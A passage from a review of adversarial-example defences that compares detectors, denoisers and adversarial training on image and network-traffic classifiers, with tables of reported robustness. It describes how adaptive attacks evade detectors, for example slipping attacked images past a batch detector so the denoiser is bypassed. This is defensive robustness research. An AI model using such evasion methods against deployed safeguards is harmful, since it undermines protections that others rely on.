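The $L_\infty$ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for SVHN, and the false alarm rates were about 2% and 10%. The Carlini-Wagner results are the best evidence that the layers can complement each other. That attack uses the $L_2$ norm, which the adversarial training did not cover, and the detector caught nearly all the examples that fooled the classifier. But the paper does not test an adaptive $L_2$ attack, which would try to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier.

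The adaptive attack did take the detector into account. It started with a successful PGD perturbation, then moved the image towards the centre of the wrong class in each encoder's space. On SVHN, this raised the defeat rate from 20.3% to 48.7%. Multiplying separately measured rates would not have shown this increase.

A stronger attack probably exists, because the adaptive attack uses the centre of a class as a rough substitute for the ten nearest neighbours, which have no useful gradient. It also fooled the classifier less often than plain PGD did, so some perturbations became harmless when they were hidden from the detector. The true white-box defeat rate on SVHN is therefore at least 48.7% and could be as high as the rate for the classifier alone, which is at least 77.4%.

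False alarms were much more common on images that the classifier mislabelled than on the rest. On SVHN, misclassified images accounted for 4.0 percentage points of the 10.0% false alarm rate. If the paper's baseline of 94.8% is the clean accuracy, the system rejected about three-quarters of the classifier's mistakes and only about 6% of its correct answers. It therefore accepted and correctly classified about 88.7% of clean images, compared with 85.3% if false alarms had been independent of the classifier's mistakes.

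Zizzo and colleagues did not test an ordinary classifier, with or without the detector. Their results show that the detector adds some resistance to an adversarially trained classifier, but not how much resistance would be lost by using the detector without adversarial training.

### A detector that decides what to denoise

*DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that never rejects an image. Its detector uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far a batch of 100 images, taken as a whole, is from a set of clean ones. If the distance is small, the images go straight to an ordinary classifier. Otherwise they first pass through a second network, the denoiser, which is meant to remove the perturbations.

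In their ablation on CIFAR-10, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the detector improved accuracy on clean images and made the system less robust:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser on every image | 85.1% | 71.8% |
| Detector decides when to use the denoiser | 94.2% | 67.5% |

An attack that this detector misses bypasses the denoiser and reaches an unprotected classifier. A detector that only rejects inputs could not have lowered robust accuracy in this way. On ImageNet, raising the detector's threshold from 0.025 to 0.030 cut robust accuracy from 53.75% to 0.46%, presumably because the attacked batches then passed as clean. The threshold in use was 0.020, so those batches seem to have scored only slightly above it.

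The exchange can still be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues also tested batches that mixed clean and attacked images. By their figures, the version with the detector is more accurate overall until somewhere between 40% and 50% of the images are attacked. But if a single attacked image arrives with 99 clean ones, the whole batch has a good chance of passing the detector, so the attacker could ignore the denoiser and attack the ordinary classifier directly.

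The attack used in these tests had access to the detector, but its objective looks wrong. As printed, it increases both the classification loss and the batch's distance from clean data. An attacker trying to evade the detector would reduce that distance. The classification loss also has a weight of only 0.01. The reported robust accuracy may therefore be too high.

The paper argues theoretically that evading such a detector weakens an attack. It proves that a classifier's error on attacked data is at most its error on clean data plus the $L^1$ divergence between the two distributions, so an attacker who makes the distributions more alike lowers the limit on the damage. However, the divergence can be as large as 2, and a limit above 1 is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. The detector also measures a different quantity, which could be small while the divergence is large.

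Zhang and colleagues also put the detector and denoiser in front of four adversarially trained classifiers. Robust accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.6 points in batches of 25 images and by 3.3 to 4.8 points in the largest batches tested. They do not say whether this attack accounted for the added layers. The combined systems reached at most about 52%, well below the 67.5% reached with an ordinary classifier. That comparison is unfair, though, because the four classifiers appear, judging from the figures, to have been only 71–75% accurate on clean images.

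### Layers against uninformed attackers

The case for two layers is strongest when the attacker knows little about either layer. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) tests all four combinations of the layers in this setting. The base classifier combines the predictions of seven ordinary models to label network traffic as benign or malicious. Traffic labeled benign then goes to an autoencoder trained only on benign traffic. If the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly, the system relabels it as malicious.

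They also trained the classifier on attacks made with FGSM and with a GAN. They made these attacks in advance against other models, so this is not adversarial training in the strict sense. These are the shares of malicious traffic that each version missed:

| Dataset | Neither layer | Autoencoder only | Training on attacks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 27.6% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 7.0% |
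| UNSW-NB15 | 14.0% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

On NSL-KDD, the two layers together performed close to how they would if they worked independently. With the autoencoder alone, 80% of the misses remained, and with adversarial training alone, 35% remained. Independent layers would therefore leave 28% of the misses, or 7.8% of malicious traffic, and the actual figure was 7.0%. Most of the gain on both datasets came from adversarial training.

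These results don't measure resistance to a white-box attacker, and they may not involve any perturbed traffic. The paper discusses the table as evidence about adversarial attacks, but its conclusion gives almost the same final figures for unmodified traffic.

The comparison also lacks false alarm rates, which may be high. The paper reports 77.7% accuracy on unmodified UNSW-NB15 traffic. If the same system missed only 0.03% of malicious traffic, nearly all of its errors were false alarms, so it flagged at least 22% of benign traffic. The same reasoning gives at least 12% for NSL-KDD. An autoencoder that relabels traffic as malicious can only raise the detection rate, so we can't tell whether it is useful without false alarm rates.

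*Shapes are not enough*, a particle physics paper, compares a detector with adversarial training. Its attack, CONSERVAttack, alters simulated collisions so that a classifier mislabels them, while leaving the distribution of each measurement and the correlations between measurements nearly unchanged. The physicists wanted to know how badly a classifier could fail on simulated data that had passed the usual checks.

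One of their tasks was to recognise collisions that produced a Higgs boson. They measured the fooling ratio, which is the share of events whose predicted label changes:

| Defence | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|
| None | About 70% |
| Training on attacks, average over ten rounds | About 20% |
| Training on attacks, best round | About 15% |
| Detector, not counting the attacks it caught | 5–8% |

The detector did better, but the attack never targeted it. The physicists generated their attacks using classifiers with the same design and training data as the target but different random starting weights. They call this grey-box, but it gives the attacker less access than the grey-box attacks described here, where the attacker has the base classifier itself. They tried white-box attacks first and found it very hard to build networks that resisted them.

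They also never combined the two defences. If the detector caught the same share of successful attacks after adversarial training as before it, the fooling ratio would fall to between 1% and 2%. The attacks that still succeed after training might well be harder to detect, though.

The detector's false alarms are another reason for caution. On a different task, it accepted only about 80% of clean events at its stricter thresholds. When the physicists trained it ten times, several of the resulting detectors rejected the same clean events, more often than chance would explain. Adding more detectors of the same kind would therefore repeat many of the false alarms.

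The four studies leave large gaps in the test. In the table, "adversarial training" includes training on attacks made in advance:

| Study | No defence | Detector only | Adversarial training only | Both | Did the attack target the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | In the adaptive test |
| Zhang and colleagues, with adversarial training | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
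| Soltani and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Shapes are not enough* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Layers with shared weaknesses

The case against layering comes mainly from He, Wei and colleagues' *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). To test whether several weak defences could make a strong one, they attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked.

One defense combined three separately designed detectors with a CIFAR-10 classifier and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Fooling the classifier alone took an average $L_2$ perturbation of 0.11, while fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, about 60% more. The larger perturbation is still far below the budget of 0.5 that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10.

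To find out why the detectors added so little, He and colleagues made attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two:

| Attack made against | Passed Gong's detector | Passed Metzen's detector | Passed Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector missed more than nine in ten attacks designed to evade either of the other two, so it added almost no protection. An attacker who knew only about Metzen's detector would have evaded all three at least 43% of the time, because Gong's detector caught at most 49% of the attacks designed against Metzen's, and Feinman's caught at most 8%.

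The other combinations were designed to work together. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions for an image with those for two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Its designers reported 99.7% accuracy against attacks that were not designed to evade it. He et al. defeated it on every image they tried. On MNIST, this took a perturbation 23% larger than defeating colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation was smaller, 0.60 compared with 0.95. An image that passes the combined check will almost always still fool the classifier after its colours are reduced, so the attack on colour reduction alone was probably far from the best possible.

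The last combination paired a general digit classifier with specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. An attacker had to make the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on the same wrong digit. The attack also succeeded on every image, with a perturbation 81% larger than it needed against an undefended classifier.

Increases of 60% or 81% do make an attack harder, and could matter if the attacker were already close to the limit on perturbation size. But the perturbations that fooled the undefended classifiers were so small that an attacker could enlarge them by this much and stay well within the limit. An adversarially trained classifier leaves less room for such increases, but He and colleagues did not test one.

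*ATHENA* (2020) agrees that two or three weak defences rarely work against every attack but argues that a large and varied collection can. It trains many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. This should help against an attack designed for only a few of them. But an informed attacker can target the whole collection, as Tramèr and colleagues did with EMPIR, a vote among three networks with different numerical precision. They cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% by running PGD on the average of the three networks' predictions. EMPIR is much smaller than the collections *ATHENA* proposes, so this result doesn't refute its argument.

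Adding a second defence to adversarial training can even cancel its benefit. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output jump, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker. Its designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over thousands of random nearby points. As with ME-Net, the attacks used in training were probably too weak.

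Mixup Inference fails less severely. It blends each image with others, classifies the blends and averages the results. Adding this layer to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier raised robust accuracy from 42.5% to 63.4% against an attack that ignored the layer. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack, robust accuracy fell to 43.9%, eliminating nearly all of the 21-point gain.

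Their work also gives a reason to think that a detector might do better with an adversarially trained classifier. One detector they broke adds noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's logits change in an unusual way. Its designers claimed that it detected 71% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The successful attack made an image's logits match those of a clean image from another class, even under noise, and the detector caught none of the altered images. Such matching is hard to achieve on an adversarially trained classifier, so Tramèr and colleagues think this attack would probably fail there, but they leave open whether another attack would work.

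### Adversarial training with a reject option

A single network can also both classify images and detect adversarial ones. Zhang and colleagues describe confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020. It trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on perturbed images, then rejects any image whose prediction falls below a confidence threshold. A 2022 method by Pang and colleagues combines the classifier's confidence with another learned measure to decide what to reject.

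Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give the correct label for a perturbed image. Training it to give a low-confidence output instead should be easier, because it doesn't have to recover the correct class, and could preserve more of its accuracy on clean images. But the protection depends entirely on rejecting low-confidence inputs, since the most likely class may still be wrong.

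An attack on such a system has to make the network confident in a wrong class. The attacker doesn't have to balance the loss of a separate detector, which removes one common source of weak evaluations. But if the attack stops as soon as the label changes, confidence will still be low, so the system will reject the input and seem more robust than it is.

The re-evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training showed that adversarial training doesn't make a rejection rule safe from stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues also argue that such methods fit their detector to a particular classifier or attack, and so may do worse on unknown attacks.

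Tramèr's reduction limits how much robustness any reject option can add. A system that can reject inputs cannot be robust at 8/255 on more images than the best possible classifier is at 4/255. Rejection can therefore add at most the difference between the best possible classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255 and at 8/255. That difference was about six points for the certified classifier discussed earlier, but it could be larger for classifiers without a mathematical guarantee.
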